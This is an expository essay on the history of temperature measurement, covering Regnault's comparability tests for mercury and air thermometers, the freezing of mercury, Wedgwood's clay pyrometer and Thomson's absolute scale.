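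Dalton had hesitated to say this because, a few years earlier, the chemist Adair Crawford seemed to have proved that the mercury thermometer was nowhere wrong by more than a degree or two. Dalton admitted that he had been "overawed by the authority of Crawford" and that an error of 12 degrees had seemed too large to propose.

Dalton also proposed a new scale. He supposed that mercury, like water, expands in proportion to the square of the temperature, measured from its freezing point. Mercury freezes at about −40 °F, which is 72 ordinary degrees below the ice point and 252 below the boiling point. The square roots of 72 and 252 are 8.49 and 15.87, and halfway between them is 12.18. Squaring this gives about 148, and subtracting 40 gives 108 °F as the ordinary reading at the midpoint of Dalton's scale. He raised it to 110 to allow for the uneven expansion of glass. His rival version of the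 law f, which links the height of the mercury to the temperature, was a curve, while De Luc's was almost a straight line.

Dalton, like De Luc, had no true temperatures to check his law against, so he argued that it made other laws simple. On his scale, the pressure of steam over water and the volume of air each grow by a constant factor with every equal step in temperature. A cooling body loses the same fraction of its excess heat in equal times, which is only roughly true on the ordinary scale. Water and mercury also expand by the same law, though they look very different in the table of fluids.

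A sophisticated conventionalist, who chooses the scale that makes the laws simplest, would accept this sort of argument. The difficulty is that Dalton's scale simplifies some laws but complicates another, that air expands in proportion to its temperature. Someone who cared more about air than about steam or cooling bodies would have chosen a different scale, and physicists did not adopt Dalton's.

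The French mineralogist René-Just Haüy had already corrected De Luc in the other direction, in a textbook of 1803. NYU's notes summarise his argument. Haüy followed Antoine Lavoisier in dividing caloric into free caloric, which raises a body's temperature, and combined caloric, which binds to the particles of matter and does not affect a thermometer. When a body warms up, some of the caloric that enters it becomes combined and makes it expand, while the rest stays free. Haüy reasoned that the molecules in colder water sit closer together and attract each other more strongly, so pushing them apart takes more combined caloric. Each degree therefore takes more heat in cold water than in hot, which makes b smaller than a in the equation above and the mixture cooler than De Luc calculated.

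Haüy's correction helps mercury, which had read a little too low, and Dalton's counts against it. Both men relied on respectable theories of heat, but Haüy could not measure the combined caloric his argument needed, and Dalton could not measure the changing heat capacity that his did. De Luc's assumption turned out to be quite good. The specific heat of water varies by only about one per cent between freezing and boiling, which would shift the temperature of the equal mixture by no more than about a quarter of a degree. But nobody could have established this in 1808 without a thermometer they already trusted.

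### Why the simplicity of gases was not enough

Gases looked more promising. In 1802 Dalton and Gay-Lussac independently found that all gases expand by the same fraction of their volume when warmed between the same two temperatures. Earlier experimenters had got very different figures for different gases, mainly because traces of water in their apparatus had turned to vapour. Caloric theorists explained the new result by arguing that the particles of a gas are so far apart that they hardly attract each other, so nothing interferes with the effect of the heat. Many concluded that gases must expand evenly and that an air thermometer therefore gives true temperatures.

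The fact that all gases expand alike does not show that they expand evenly. They could all expand faster and faster as they warm, and by exactly the same amounts. As Chang puts it, "Not all functions of one variable are linear!" Dalton had helped to discover that gases expand alike, but he did not believe that they expand evenly. By his measurements, 1,000 volumes of air at the ice point become 1,376 at the boiling point. At the true midpoint, the air would fill 1,188 volumes if it expanded evenly, but about 1,173 under Dalton's law of expansion.

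Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to fill this gap with a derivation in 1821. He supposed that each molecule of a gas holds an amount *c* of free caloric, which makes the molecules repel each other. He also supposed that the molecules constantly give off caloric into the space around them and take it in again. He defined the temperature T as the density of the caloric in that space.

Let ρ be the density of the gas. The repulsion between two molecules is proportional to c², and the pressure of one layer of gas on the next is also proportional to ρ². So the pressure is

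P = K₁ρ²c²,

where K₁ is a constant. The amount of caloric that each molecule exchanges with its surroundings depends on how much caloric there is nearby, which is proportional to ρc, and on how much the molecule has to give, which is c. So the temperature is

T = K₂ρc².

Dividing the first equation by the second gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. Since the density of a fixed quantity of gas is inversely proportional to its volume V, this becomes

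P = KT/V.

If the pressure stays constant, the volume is proportional to the temperature, and the air thermometer is correct.

The algebra works, but the conclusion depends on the second equation, and nobody could observe the caloric between molecules to check that equation. Laplace also could not say exactly how the force between two particles of caloric varies with distance, which he needed to calculate anything else from the theory. His final formula has the same form as the modern gas law, but caloric does not exist, and deriving a good formula from false premises gives little reason to believe the formula. Physicists gradually gave up Laplace's theory, and with it this argument for the air thermometer.

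### Regnault's test

Henri Victor Regnault began working on the problem in the 1840s, when many physicists had lost faith in theories of heat. He had become professor of chemistry at the École Polytechnique in Paris at 30, and he had a well-funded laboratory and a reputation as the most exact experimenter in Europe. He wanted to measure things without assuming any theory.

De Luc wanted to show that a thermometer gave the true temperature, but Regnault only required that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, a property he called comparability. If mercury thermometers give the true temperature, any two of them must give the same reading in the same bath. If two disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the true temperature.

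De Luc had used this test too, though less systematically. He found that alcohol thermometers disagreed when they were filled with spirit of different strengths. Makers could solve this by agreeing on a standard strength only if they could measure strength precisely. This serious objection to alcohol did not depend on any assumption about the specific heat of water.

Regnault applied the test to mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass. NYU's notes reproduce his figures, with air thermometer readings in the first column.

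| Air | Ordinary glass | Swedish glass | Green glass | Crystal from Choisy-le-Roi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 149.80 | 150.15 | 150.30 | 150.40 |
| 200 | 199.70 | 200.50 | 200.80 | 201.25 |
| 250 | 250.05 | 251.44 | 251.85 | 253.00 |
| 300 | 301.08 | – | – | 305.72 |
| 350 | 354.00 | – | – | 360.50 |

The thermometers all read 100 at the steam point, and between 0 and 100 °C the mercury thermometers differed by at most 0.3 degrees, according to *High Temperatures*. At higher temperatures they differed more, and when the air thermometer read 350, two of them read 360.5 and 354. The air readings are convenient for labeling the rows, but the test doesn't need them, because the 6.5-degree difference between the two mercury thermometers would count against mercury just as much without them.

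When a mercury thermometer warms up, its glass expands too and makes room for some of the extra mercury, so the column shows only the difference between the two expansions. The Encyclopaedia Britannica of 1860 gives Regnault's figure for mercury's expansion as one part in 55 between the freezing and boiling points of water, which is small enough for the behaviour of the glass to have a noticeable effect. Regnault could not solve this by naming one kind of glass as the standard, because thermometers made of the same glass also gave different readings if the makers had heated and cooled it differently.

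He then tested air. His thermometer was a glass bulb of air, connected by thin tubes to a column of mercury that measured the pressure. He kept the air at the same volume and let the pressure rise as it got hotter. If P₀ is the pressure in melting ice, P₁₀₀ the pressure in steam and P the pressure in the bath, then the temperature on this scale is

T = 100 × (P − P₀) / (P₁₀₀ − P₀).

This time he varied the amount of air in the bulb. In the trial below, one thermometer held air at a pressure of 763 mm of mercury at the ice point, and the other held thinner air at 583 mm.

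| Denser air (°C) | Thinner air (°C) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 95.57 | 95.57 | 0.00 |
| 155.99 | 155.82 | 0.17 |
| 212.25 | 212.27 | −0.02 |
| 239.17 | 239.21 | −0.04 |
| 281.07 | 280.85 | 0.22 |
| 339.68 | 339.39 | 0.29 |

*High Temperatures* reports another trial, in which the air in one bulb was nearly twice as dense as the air in the other. The two readings differed by at most 0.13 degrees, at about 324 °C. Regnault concluded that the air thermometer was "a perfectly comparable instrument".

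The glass did not spoil these thermometers too, because air responds to heat much more strongly than mercury does. Its pressure rises by almost 37 per cent between the ice point and the steam point, about twenty times the proportion by which mercury expands. The same small irregularity in the glass therefore has about a twentieth of the effect on an air thermometer.

Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within a few tenths of a degree, though the difference in density could well have made them disagree. Regnault found that dense air shows a slightly larger percentage increase in pressure than thin air between the fixed points. The increase is 36.6 per cent from a starting pressure of 266 mm and 37.1 per cent from 3,655 mm. This does not by itself make the readings differ, because the formula divides by each thermometer's own pressure increase between the fixed points.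 Two air thermometers disagree only if pressure rises more evenly in one than in the other.

Regnault then compared air with other gases. Thermometers filled with hydrogen and carbonic acid (carbon dioxide) agreed with the air thermometer to within about 0.2 degrees up to about 325 °C, and he put the differences down to experimental error. But one filled with sulphurous acid (sulphur dioxide) read half a degree below the air thermometer at 137 °C and almost three degrees below it at 321 °C. Because gas thermometers could disagree, he had to specify which gas he meant. He chose air, and wrote that the air thermometer was the only one he would use above 100 °C.

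### What the test assumed

Regnault's reasoning needs one assumption, that a real property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value. If a bath has only one temperature, two thermometers that read 360.5 and 354 in it cannot both be right.

This principle does not follow from logic, and it is hard to see how experience could prove it. If two good thermometers in one bath gave different readings, nobody would conclude that the water had two temperatures at once. They would stir the water, in case one end was warmer, and then look for a fault in the thermometers. Chang regards such principles as conditions on what people can accept as real, and he allows that they might be false. For Granados Mateo, such agreement between readings is the minimum requirement for a measurable quantity. An operationalist could still reconcile the readings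 by saying that each kind of glass defines its own temperature, but there would then be a different temperature for each glassmaker.

De Luc obtained the temperature of a mixture in two ways, by calculation and by reading a thermometer, and compared the results. Chang calls this overdetermination. Agreement between the two results supports the assumptions behind them, and disagreement counts against them. But the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment tests a whole group of assumptions together. When mercury read 38.6 instead of the calculated 40, the discrepancy could come from the mercury, the specific heat of water or heat that had escaped from the vessel. Dalton and Haüy both blamed the specific heat, but drew opposite conclusions from the same numbers.

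Regnault also determined the same temperature twice, but he used the same type of thermometer both times. His test used no theory of caloric, so no theorist could defend mercury by adjusting one. Chang calls this "minimalist overdetermination", and it explains why Regnault's result lasted when De Luc's did not. Supporters of Irvine and Lavoisier could disagree about everything De Luc had assumed and still agree that mercury readings of 360.5 and 354 for the same temperature were inconsistent.

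### The mercury inside the air thermometer

The thin connecting tubes in Regnault's apparatus were outside the bath, so the air in them was cooler than the air in the bulb, and he had to correct for that. For this correction, he measured the temperature of the air in the tubes with mercury thermometers, a type he had just shown to be unreliable.

NYU's notes list four replies that Chang gives on Regnault's behalf. The tubes held very little air, so an error in its temperature could not matter much. The tubes also stayed fairly cool, and mercury thermometers go badly wrong only at high temperatures. Mercury and air thermometers agree well between 0 and 100 °C, and a little above. Lastly, Regnault judged the air thermometer by whether its final readings agreed, so he did not need to justify separately how he got them.

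The last of these is weaker than it looks. If two air thermometers have bulbs and tubes of the same size, a mistake about the temperature of the tubes shifts both readings by the same amount, whatever the density of the air, so comparing them would not reveal the error. Keeping the amount of air in the tubes small is a much better defence. Suppose the tubes had a hundredth of the volume of the bulb, and a mercury thermometer beside them was wrong by 0.3 degrees at room temperature. With the bulb at 340 °C, the final reading would be wrong by only about a hundredth of a degree. Because such errors had so little effect on the result, Regnault could use a poor thermometer to help build a better one.

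### What the test could not show

Regnault did not prove that the pressure of air rises evenly with temperature, because no test of comparability could. If somebody renumbered all his air thermometers by the squared rule, T = 100u², two that agreed before would still agree, since equal numbers have equal squares. Agreement between air thermometers shows that they all follow the same law f, but not what that law is.

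The comparability test could also have failed to single out one type of thermometer, either by eliminating every type or by passing several that disagreed with each other. Sulphurous acid shows that the second outcome was a real possibility. If thermometers filled with it had agreed among themselves as well as the air thermometers did, Regnault would have had two consistent scales almost three degrees apart at 321 °C and would have needed another reason to prefer air.

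Regnault varied the density of the air and the kind of gas, but as Granados Mateo notes, there is always something else to vary, and at some point a trained experimenter has to judge that the agreement is good enough to stop testing. Regnault's trials also went no higher than about 340 °C.

Regnault's conclusions held up well within those limits. Dixon's textbook, published only two years after Regnault's full results, has a section on the comparability of thermometers. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* calls Regnault's reasons "cogent" and adds that James Joule and William Thomson had since found that air thermometers agree in practice with a scale derived from theory. Outside the laboratory, people kept using mercury thermometers, which are much easier to carry and read.

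More exact measurements later revealed differences between gases that were far too small for Regnault to detect. In the 1880s Pierre Chappuis, at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris, compared thermometers filled with hydrogen, nitrogen and carbonic acid between 0 and 100 °C. In the middle of the range, nitrogen read about 0.01 degrees higher than hydrogen and about 0.06 degrees higher than carbonic acid. Because these differences were systematic, an exact scale had to be defined with a particular gas. The Bureau chose hydrogen, kept at constant volume, with a pressure of 1,000 mm of mercury at the ice point. The first international temperature scale, in 1889, used this thermometer. It could not measure very hot things such as furnaces, because the pressure of the hydrogen would have been too high for the apparatus.

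## How was temperature measured where no thermometer worked?

A mercury thermometer works only while its mercury is liquid, between about −38 and 675 °F (−39 and 357 °C). Siberian winters can be colder, and pottery kilns are hotter. In the eighteenth century people wanted to measure both, and they knew the mercury thermometer's degrees best.

### Frozen mercury

In January 1735 the naturalist Johann Georg Gmelin, crossing Siberia on a Russian expedition, recorded −120 °F at Yeniseisk. Birds were falling out of the air as if dead. Gmelin thought his thermometer proved how cold it was, because the instrument was "not subject to the same deception as the senses".

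In 1783 the army physician Charles Blagden explained in *History of the Congelation of Quicksilver* why Gmelin's thermometer had read too low. Mercury shrinks as much when it freezes as it would if it cooled by 400 or 500 degrees. Once part of the mercury in Gmelin's bulb had frozen, this shrinkage lowered the column, and its height no longer showed how cold the air was. Blagden thought the true temperature was only a few degrees below −39.

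At Kirenga Fort in 1737, Gmelin's thermometer stood at −46 for two days, and then at noon he found it at −108. He wrote this down, ran back to check, and saw it at −102 and rising. Half an hour later it was at −19. According to Blagden, the thin thread of mercury in the tube had frozen and stuck at −46. When the weather turned milder, the thread melted and ran down into the space that the shrunken mercury had left in the bulb, so the reading fell 62 degrees because the air was getting warmer. Then the mercury in the bulb thawed too, and the column rose to the real temperature.

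The winter before, at Yakutsk, a colleague had sent Gmelin a note saying, correctly, that the mercury in his barometer had frozen. Blagden identifies the colleague as probably the astronomer Louis de l'Isle de la Croyère. Gmelin went to look, saw the column broken into small, solid-looking cylinders, and blamed water left over from cleaning the mercury with vinegar and salt. He argued that the same mercury, once dried, stayed liquid in much greater cold. But he judged the cold by his thermometer, which could not show which of two days was colder when the temperature was below −39.

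Joseph Adam Braun, a professor in St Petersburg, froze mercury by accident in December 1759 while trying to see how far he could lower a thermometer with a mixture of nitric acid and snow. The reading fell to −100, then to −244 and −352. When he took the thermometer out, the mercury did not move for over twelve minutes. Eleven days later he broke the bulb of another thermometer and found that the mercury inside was a shining solid he could flatten with a pestle. He still believed his readings, so he put the freezing point hundreds of degrees too low. Blagden remarks that if Braun had started with an alcohol thermometer, it would have sunk only a few degrees and he would probably have given up.

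### The freezing point of mercury

A mercury thermometer used to measure mercury's freezing point may itself freeze. In *Observations on Mr. Hutchins's Experiments for Determining the Degree of Cold*, Cavendish describes his way around this problem. He hung a small thermometer inside a glass ball two-thirds of an inch wide and filled the ball with mercury. The ball went into a freezing mixture. Cavendish knew from water and from melted tin and lead that a freezing liquid normally stays at one temperature until all of it is solid, so the outer mercury should hold the inner thermometer at the freezing point. He also supplied a second thermometer to go directly into the mixture. As long as that one kept falling, the mixture was still cold enough to freeze mercury.

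In *Experiments for ascertaining the Point of Mercurial Congelation*, Thomas Hutchins reported the results from Albany Fort on Hudson's Bay, where he was governor. In the first trial, the jacketed thermometer sank to −40 and stayed there for about half an hour. The bare one fell to −448, although an alcohol thermometer showed that the mixture was only 2½ degrees colder than mercury's freezing point. In the second trial, the jacketed thermometer sank to −43 and then rose to −40, because mercury, like water, can stay liquid a little below its freezing point. Some later trials failed because the mercury in the jacketed thermometer froze before the mercury around it, and the column fell past −40 without stopping.

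When the instruments came back to London, Cavendish checked their fixed points by the method of the Royal Society committee he had chaired. One thermometer read 215.3 in boiling water instead of 212, because its maker had let the mercury in the stem stay cool when marking the boiling point. About 183 of its degrees therefore equaled 180 correct ones. It had read −40 in freezing mercury, which was 72 of its degrees below the ice point, or about 70⅔ correct degrees. The freezing point of mercury was therefore 32 − 70⅔, or nearly −39 °F.

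This temperature is on the mercury scale, so it is right only if mercury contracts as evenly below the ice point as above it. De Luc had argued that mercury does and alcohol does not. Hutchins dipped two alcohol thermometers into the frozen mercury, and they read about −29 and −30. Alcohol had therefore fallen some 62 degrees from the ice point, while mercury had fallen 72. Alcohol lags behind mercury by about as much just above the ice point. The two fluids still gave different temperatures, and mercury could not help settle which was right in any greater cold, because it would be frozen.

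In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet used two other methods described in NYU's notes, the air thermometer and the thermocouple, which is a junction of two metals (here bismuth and copper) that produces an electric current when heated or cooled. He found that the two agreed in a paste made with dry ice, which is much colder than freezing mercury. With the thermocouple, he measured the freezing point of mercury as −40.5 °C, and six alcohol thermometers all read within half a degree of that. Hutchins's alcohol thermometers had been about ten Fahrenheit degrees off, so their makers had probably set the degrees wrongly. According to Chang, the expansion of alcohol seemed to be proportional to the expansion of air and to the thermocouple's current from the freezing point of water down to the temperature of the paste.

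Nobody had shown that any of these three effects changed evenly with temperature in the cold. But air pressure, electric current and the volume of alcohol are physically very different, and it would be odd if all three were uneven in the same way. The methods agreed on a freezing point for mercury almost two degrees below the modern value of −38.8 °C, but this was still enough to rule out Braun's figure, which was hundreds of degrees away.

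### Wedgwood's clay

The English potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to know how hot his kilns were, but words such as "red heat" and "white heat" were too vague. He had been recording where in the kiln each piece stood, but the top in one firing might be no hotter than the middle in another. He first tried measuring the heat with a clay that darkened from flesh colour to nearly black as it got hotter. This was hard to use because people see shades differently and cannot convey them in words.

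Then he noticed that clay shrinks in the fire, and keeps shrinking as the fire gets hotter. Wedgwood, in *An Attempt to Make a Thermometer for Measuring the Higher Degrees*, described in 1782 how to use this. Two brass strips, 24 inches long, lie on a plate so that they are half an inch apart at one end and three-tenths at the other. An unfired piece of clay half an inch wide just fits the wide end, which is zero. After firing, the piece is narrower and slides further in. The strips carry 240 divisions, so each degree stands for a shrinkage of

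0.2 / 240 = 1/1,200 of an inch,

or one part in 600 of the original width. Copper melted at 27 degrees, when the clay had shrunk by 4.5 per cent. Silver melted at 28, gold at 32 and cast iron at 130.

The shrinkage is permanent, so Wedgwood could take the clay out and measure it cold. He could also estimate how hot ancient potters had made their kilns by reheating fragments of Roman and Etruscan ware until they began to shrink again, which happened between 20 and 32 degrees on his scale. He found that what workmen called white heat ranged from 27 to 160 degrees.

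Wedgwood's scale was useful on its own, but it was not connected to any other. It began at red heat, well above the boiling point of mercury, and nobody knew how many Fahrenheit degrees equaled one Wedgwood degree.

### The silver link

Two years later, in *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire*, Wedgwood tried to join the two scales with a piece of silver. Silver expands when heated, and it stays solid both at temperatures that mercury can measure and at some that clay can. He laid it in a second tapering gauge, made of clay that hardly expanded, and noted how far the silver went before it stuck.

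He first compared silver with mercury. He set the silver's zero in spring water at 50 °F. In boiling water, 162 degrees hotter, the silver expanded by 8 divisions, or 20¼ °F per division. In boiling mercury, which he took to be at 600 °F, it expanded by 27½ divisions, or 20 °F per division. The two results were so close that silver seemed to expand evenly, and he used 20 °F per division from then on.

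Next he compared silver with clay. He put both in an oven for enamelling pottery, packed earthenware around them to even out the heat, and took readings at two temperatures. The silver stood at 66 when the clay showed 2¼ degrees, and at 92 when the clay showed 6¼. In Fahrenheit these are

50 + 66 × 20 = 1,370

50 + 92 × 20 = 1,890.

Four clay degrees therefore covered 520 Fahrenheit degrees, which is 130 to each, and the zero of the clay scale fell at 1,370 − 2¼ × 130 = 1,077½ °F. For any clay reading W, the temperature is

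F = 1,077½ + 130 × W.

Copper melts at 27 degrees on Wedgwood's scale, which his formula converts to 1,077½ + 3,510, or about 4,587 °F. Its actual melting point is 1,984 °F. The error for cast iron is much larger. The formula gives 17,977 °F, while the modern range is about 2,100 to 2,190 °F.

Wedgwood's calibration was already wrong inside the oven, where his silver was still solid at what he calculated to be 1,890 °F, although silver melts at 1,763 °F. Chaldecott's *Josiah Wedgwood (1730-95)* lists several causes. Silver expands more per degree when hot, so each division on the silver scale represented fewer degrees than Wedgwood supposed. Clay also keeps shrinking the longer it stays in the fire. Wedgwood had tested for this and concluded that a few minutes were enough, but the pieces he used for the calibration were in the oven for hours.

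Mercury boils at 675 °F, not the 600 Wedgwood used. Correcting this alone would have made his conversion worse, raising each silver division to 22.7 °F and copper's melting point to about 5,200 °F. But he might then have noticed a problem, because 22.7 does not match the 20¼ he got from boiling water, and he would have lost his evidence that silver expands evenly.

Wedgwood's most damaging assumption was that clay shrinks evenly as it gets hotter. By modern measurements, one of his degrees averages 26 °F between a red heat visible in daylight (his zero, about 1,036 °F) and the melting point of silver (28 on his scale), but less than 4 °F from there to the melting point of cast iron. No single number could therefore convert his scale to Fahrenheit, but Wedgwood derived one from four degrees near the bottom and applied it to the rest.

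He did look for an independent check. He had read a summary of Lavoisier and Laplace's new method of measuring the heat in a body by how much ice it melted. He built an ice calorimeter in earthenware and tried it first with a piece of clay from boiling water. The clay melted 22 grains of ice, then 12 in a second trial, and then not quite three drops, after which he found it frozen to the ice. Chaldecott attributes this to the ice having been colder than its melting point, so that it froze the water again. Lavoisier and Laplace had warned against using such cold ice, but the summary left the warning out.

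### Why chemists preferred the rivals

Buyers of Wedgwood's pyrometer (an instrument for high temperatures) included Lavoisier and Joseph Priestley. Critics soon complained that his Fahrenheit figures were far too high, but they had no trustworthy furnace thermometer of their own, and each alternative rested on an assumption much like Wedgwood's. Measuring the expansion of a platinum bar works only if platinum expands evenly. Dropping hot metal into ice or water works only if the metal's specific heat is the same at all temperatures. Timing how long a hot body takes to cool requires knowing the law of cooling. Air thermometers were not well justified until Regnault tested them in the 1840s, and his tests stopped at about 340 °C.

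Most of the figures below, in degrees Fahrenheit, are from Chaldecott.

| Year | Who | Method | Silver melts | Copper melts | Gold melts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1782–84 | Josiah Wedgwood | Shrinking clay | 4,717 | 4,587 | 5,237 |
| 1810 | Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau | Shrinking clay, new conversion | 1,893 | 2,205 | 2,518 |
| 1821 | John Frederic Daniell | Expansion of platinum | 2,233 | 2,548 | 2,590 |
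| 1827 | James Prinsep | Alloys, checked with an air thermometer | 1,830 | – | – |
| 1830 | John Frederic Daniell | Expansion of platinum, improved | 1,873 | 1,996 | 2,016 |
| 1836 | Claude Pouillet | Thermocouple, calibrated with an air thermometer | 1,832 | – | 2,192 |
| 1879 | Jules Violle | Calorimetry | 1,749 | 1,929 | 1,895 |
| – | Modern value | – | 1,763 | 1,984 | 1,948 |

Chang, quoted in NYU's notes, argues that the rival standards were each as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other." Errors in the expansion of platinum are unrelated to errors in the specific heat of a metal, so if both methods put the melting point of silver near 1,800 °F, either both are roughly right or they happen to be wrong by the same amount. No other method gave a figure near Wedgwood's 4,717 °F.

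The table overstates how much independent methods agreed. Prinsep and Pouillet came within two degrees of each other for silver, but both relied on air thermometers. Guyton got his new conversion (zero at 517 °F, with 62½ °F to each clay degree) by comparing clay with his own platinum instrument, which Chaldecott doubts could work above about 600 °C (1,112 °F). Methods can also agree on a wrong answer. The two rival results for the melting point of soft iron in NYU's notes, 3,988 and 3,902 °F, are within 90 degrees of each other and at least 1,000 degrees too high.

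Chang may also judge the clay a little too favorably, since it fails Regnault's test of comparability even without being compared with rival methods. Wedgwood's first supply of clay was almost gone by the end of 1782, and the new clay, though from the same place, shrank differently. With the later pieces, other people found that silver melted at 22 degrees on Wedgwood's scale instead of 28, a difference of 780 °F by his conversion. French chemists had even more trouble. War probably cut them off from his factory, and they made their own pieces from a published analysis that gave the clay 64 per cent silica, when the analyst's real figure was 47.

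The clay also showed copper melting just below silver, when it actually melts more than 200 °F above it. Wedgwood's own trials had put copper at 32 or 33 on his scale, but he preferred the 27 that an assayer at the London Mint obtained with purer metal.

### Conformity and overlap

Chang gives two conditions for extending a concept such as temperature into a new range. The first, conformity, requires the new standard to fit whatever the concept already means there. Even without a pyrometer, people could tell that a furnace which melts iron is hotter than one which doesn't. The second, overlap, requires the old and new standards to give consistent results in any range where both work.

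Gmelin's thermometer failed on conformity when it showed a swing of 89 degrees in half an hour, which anyone outdoors would have noticed. Wedgwood's clay conformed well enough, except for copper, but in 1782 its scale did not overlap with mercury's. Wedgwood later estimated the gap between mercury's boiling point and the start of the clay scale at nearly 480 degrees.

Wedgwood used silver to cover this gap. Its range overlapped with mercury's below and clay's above, so formally it met both conditions. But every join between scales adds an error, and a short overlap provides little evidence about the rest of the range. Chang compares the combined scale to "a bridge made of three twisted planks". The overlap between silver and clay covered four degrees of a scale on which Wedgwood's best furnace reached 160.

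Makers of metal pyrometers extrapolated instead. They measured how a metal expands at temperatures where mercury thermometers work, and assumed that the same law holds in a furnace. This method needs only one range where both instruments work, but measurements in that range can't show where the law stops holding. Braun had extrapolated without knowing it when he read −352 on the mercury scale as if mercury still contracted evenly there. It had stopped doing so more than 300 degrees above that reading.

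Another approach is to use one standard for the whole range, so that no scales have to be joined. Alcohol works in the cold, but Hutchins's readings showed that it agrees poorly with mercury where the two overlap. Platinum was a candidate for high temperatures because it expands steadily and survives most furnaces, but it softens at red heat and eventually melts. Air does neither, but the vessel holding it limits its range, so experimenters tried bulbs of gold and platinum in place of glass.

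### Is it still temperature?

The American physicist Percy Bridgman worked on extreme pressures and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts, had to devise one new gauge after another because he kept exceeding the range of the old ones. In 1927 he set out the operationalist view at length, and held that each way of measuring ought strictly to have its own name. He allowed one name for two methods that agree where they overlap, but only as a practical convenience. On this view, Wedgwood's 4,587 °F for copper would not contradict Daniell's 1,996 °F, because the two men used different methods.

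That does not fit well with how people behaved. Wedgwood already had a working scale for kilns, and he still went to great trouble to connect it to Fahrenheit's. Chang takes this as a sign that, even before anyone could measure the heat of a kiln, people thought of it as the same property as the heat of a room, only more of it. Wedgwood's critics must have thought so too, or they could not have called his figures too high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that one can ask whether a method of measurement is valid only if the concept means more than the method.

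Bridgman's warning holds up better than his theory of meaning. He observed that "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff", and arithmetic has none either. Wedgwood converted his scale to Fahrenheit up to the last mark on his gauge, 240 degrees, which he listed as 32,277 °F. He presented the Royal Society with the whole scale drawn on a very long roll.

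## What did a theory of heat add when it came?

In 1845 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked in Paris alongside Regnault, whose air thermometers agreed with each other better than any others. In his 1848 paper *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale*, Thomson wrote that these results made practical thermometry as good as anyone could wish, but he called the air scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". A rigorous air scale still had to name a particular gas at a particular pressure, and its degrees were equal only because people had agreed to count equal expansions of that gas as equal steps.

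Thomson believed that experiments had ruled out a scale that counts equal additions of heat as equal steps, because the specific heats of bodies vary with temperature. They also vary differently in different substances, so a scale based on heating water would disagree with one based on heating iron, and somebody would again have to choose a substance.

Thomson wanted an absolute temperature, by which he meant one defined without reference to any substance, not one counted from absolute zero. Guillaume Amontons (1663–1705) had already extrapolated the falling pressure of cooled air to the point where the pressure would vanish, and treated that point as the complete absence of heat. But a scale counted from that point still depends on how air behaves.

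### The Carnot engine

Thomson found what he needed in the theory of steam engines. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot had asked what was the most mechanical work an engine could get from a given quantity of heat. He reasoned that heat does work by passing from a hot body to a cold one, much as water drives a waterwheel by falling from a higher level to a lower one.

Carnot imagined an engine in which a piston closes a cylinder of gas or steam, and the cylinder can touch a hot body or a cold body. The engine repeats four strokes.

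1. The cylinder touches the hot body. The gas takes in heat and expands, pushing the piston out, but stays at the temperature of the hot body.
2. Nothing touches the cylinder. The gas keeps expanding with no heat coming in, so it cools to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The cylinder touches the cold body. An outside force pushes the piston in, and the gas gives heat to the cold body.
4. Nothing touches the cylinder again. Further pushing warms the gas until it returns to its original volume and temperature.

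The gas pushes harder when it is hot than when it is cold, so the engine produces more work as the gas expands than it uses to compress the gas.

Carnot's ideal engine has no friction, and heat never passes between things at different temperatures. It can therefore be run backwards, using work to move heat from the cold body to the hot one.

Suppose an ideal air engine got 12 units of work from some quantity of heat, while an ideal steam engine between the same two bodies got only 10. Ten of the air engine's 12 units would be enough to drive the steam engine backwards and return all the heat to the hot body. The pair could then run forever, producing 2 units of work from nothing in every round. Carnot took this to be impossible, so the work an ideal engine gets from a given quantity of heat must depend only on the temperatures of the two bodies, not on what fills the cylinder.

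### Equal degrees, equal work

Thomson used this result to define a temperature scale. On his proposed scale, a unit of heat passing from a body at T degrees to a body at T − 1 degrees produces the same amount of work whatever T is.

Thomson measured heat in units of the amount that warms a kilogramme of water from 0 to 1 °C, and work in metre-kilogrammes, the work of lifting a kilogramme by a metre. He calculated that a unit of heat passing from 100 °C to 0 °C would yield 135.7 metre-kilogrammes of work. A perfect one-horsepower engine, with its boiler at 100 °C and its condenser cooled by ice, would melt slightly less than a pound of ice a minute.

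Thomson kept 0 and 100 at the usual fixed points, so each of the hundred degrees between them corresponds to 1.357 metre-kilogrammes of work. On an air thermometer, the amount per degree varies. By his figures, the five degrees from 0 to 5 °C yield about 7.7 metre-kilogrammes and the five from 95 to 100 °C yield about 6.0. The table uses values from his comparison of the two scales, which NYU's notes reproduce.

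| Air thermometer (°C) | Thomson's first scale |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 22.2 |
| 50 | 53.3 |
| 80 | 82.0 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 150 | 141.9 |
| 200 | 180.4 |

This scale has no lowest point. Air would shrink to nothing at about −273 on the air thermometer, but Thomson noted that this temperature is infinitely far down his scale.

### No one can build the engine

To apply Thomson's definition literally, we would have to run a Carnot engine between the object we want to measure and a body of known temperature, then measure the work it does. Nobody can do this, because real pistons rub and real cylinders leak heat. Heat also flows only where there is a difference in temperature, and a Carnot engine allows none between its gas and the body heating or cooling it, so a stroke that exchanges heat would take forever.

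Thomson calculated the work instead, by imagining an engine filled with water and steam. In the first stroke, heat boils some of the water, and the steam pushes the piston out at one pressure. In the third, the steam condenses at a slightly lower pressure. If the two temperatures are close together, the work W from a quantity of heat H is roughly the volume gained in boiling multiplied by the difference in pressure:

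W/H = (1 − σ)(p₁ − p₂)/k.

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pressures, and k is the heat needed to produce a litre of steam. The small correction σ, the density of steam divided by that of water, accounts for the volume the water took up before it boiled. Adding up many such steps gives the work for a larger interval.

Regnault had measured the pressures, using an air thermometer for the temperature. But Thomson needed the heat required to make a litre of steam, and Regnault had measured it per kilogramme and had not yet published the density of steam. Thomson estimated the density by assuming that steam obeys the same simple laws as a gas. He warned that this assumption could be badly wrong towards 230 °C.

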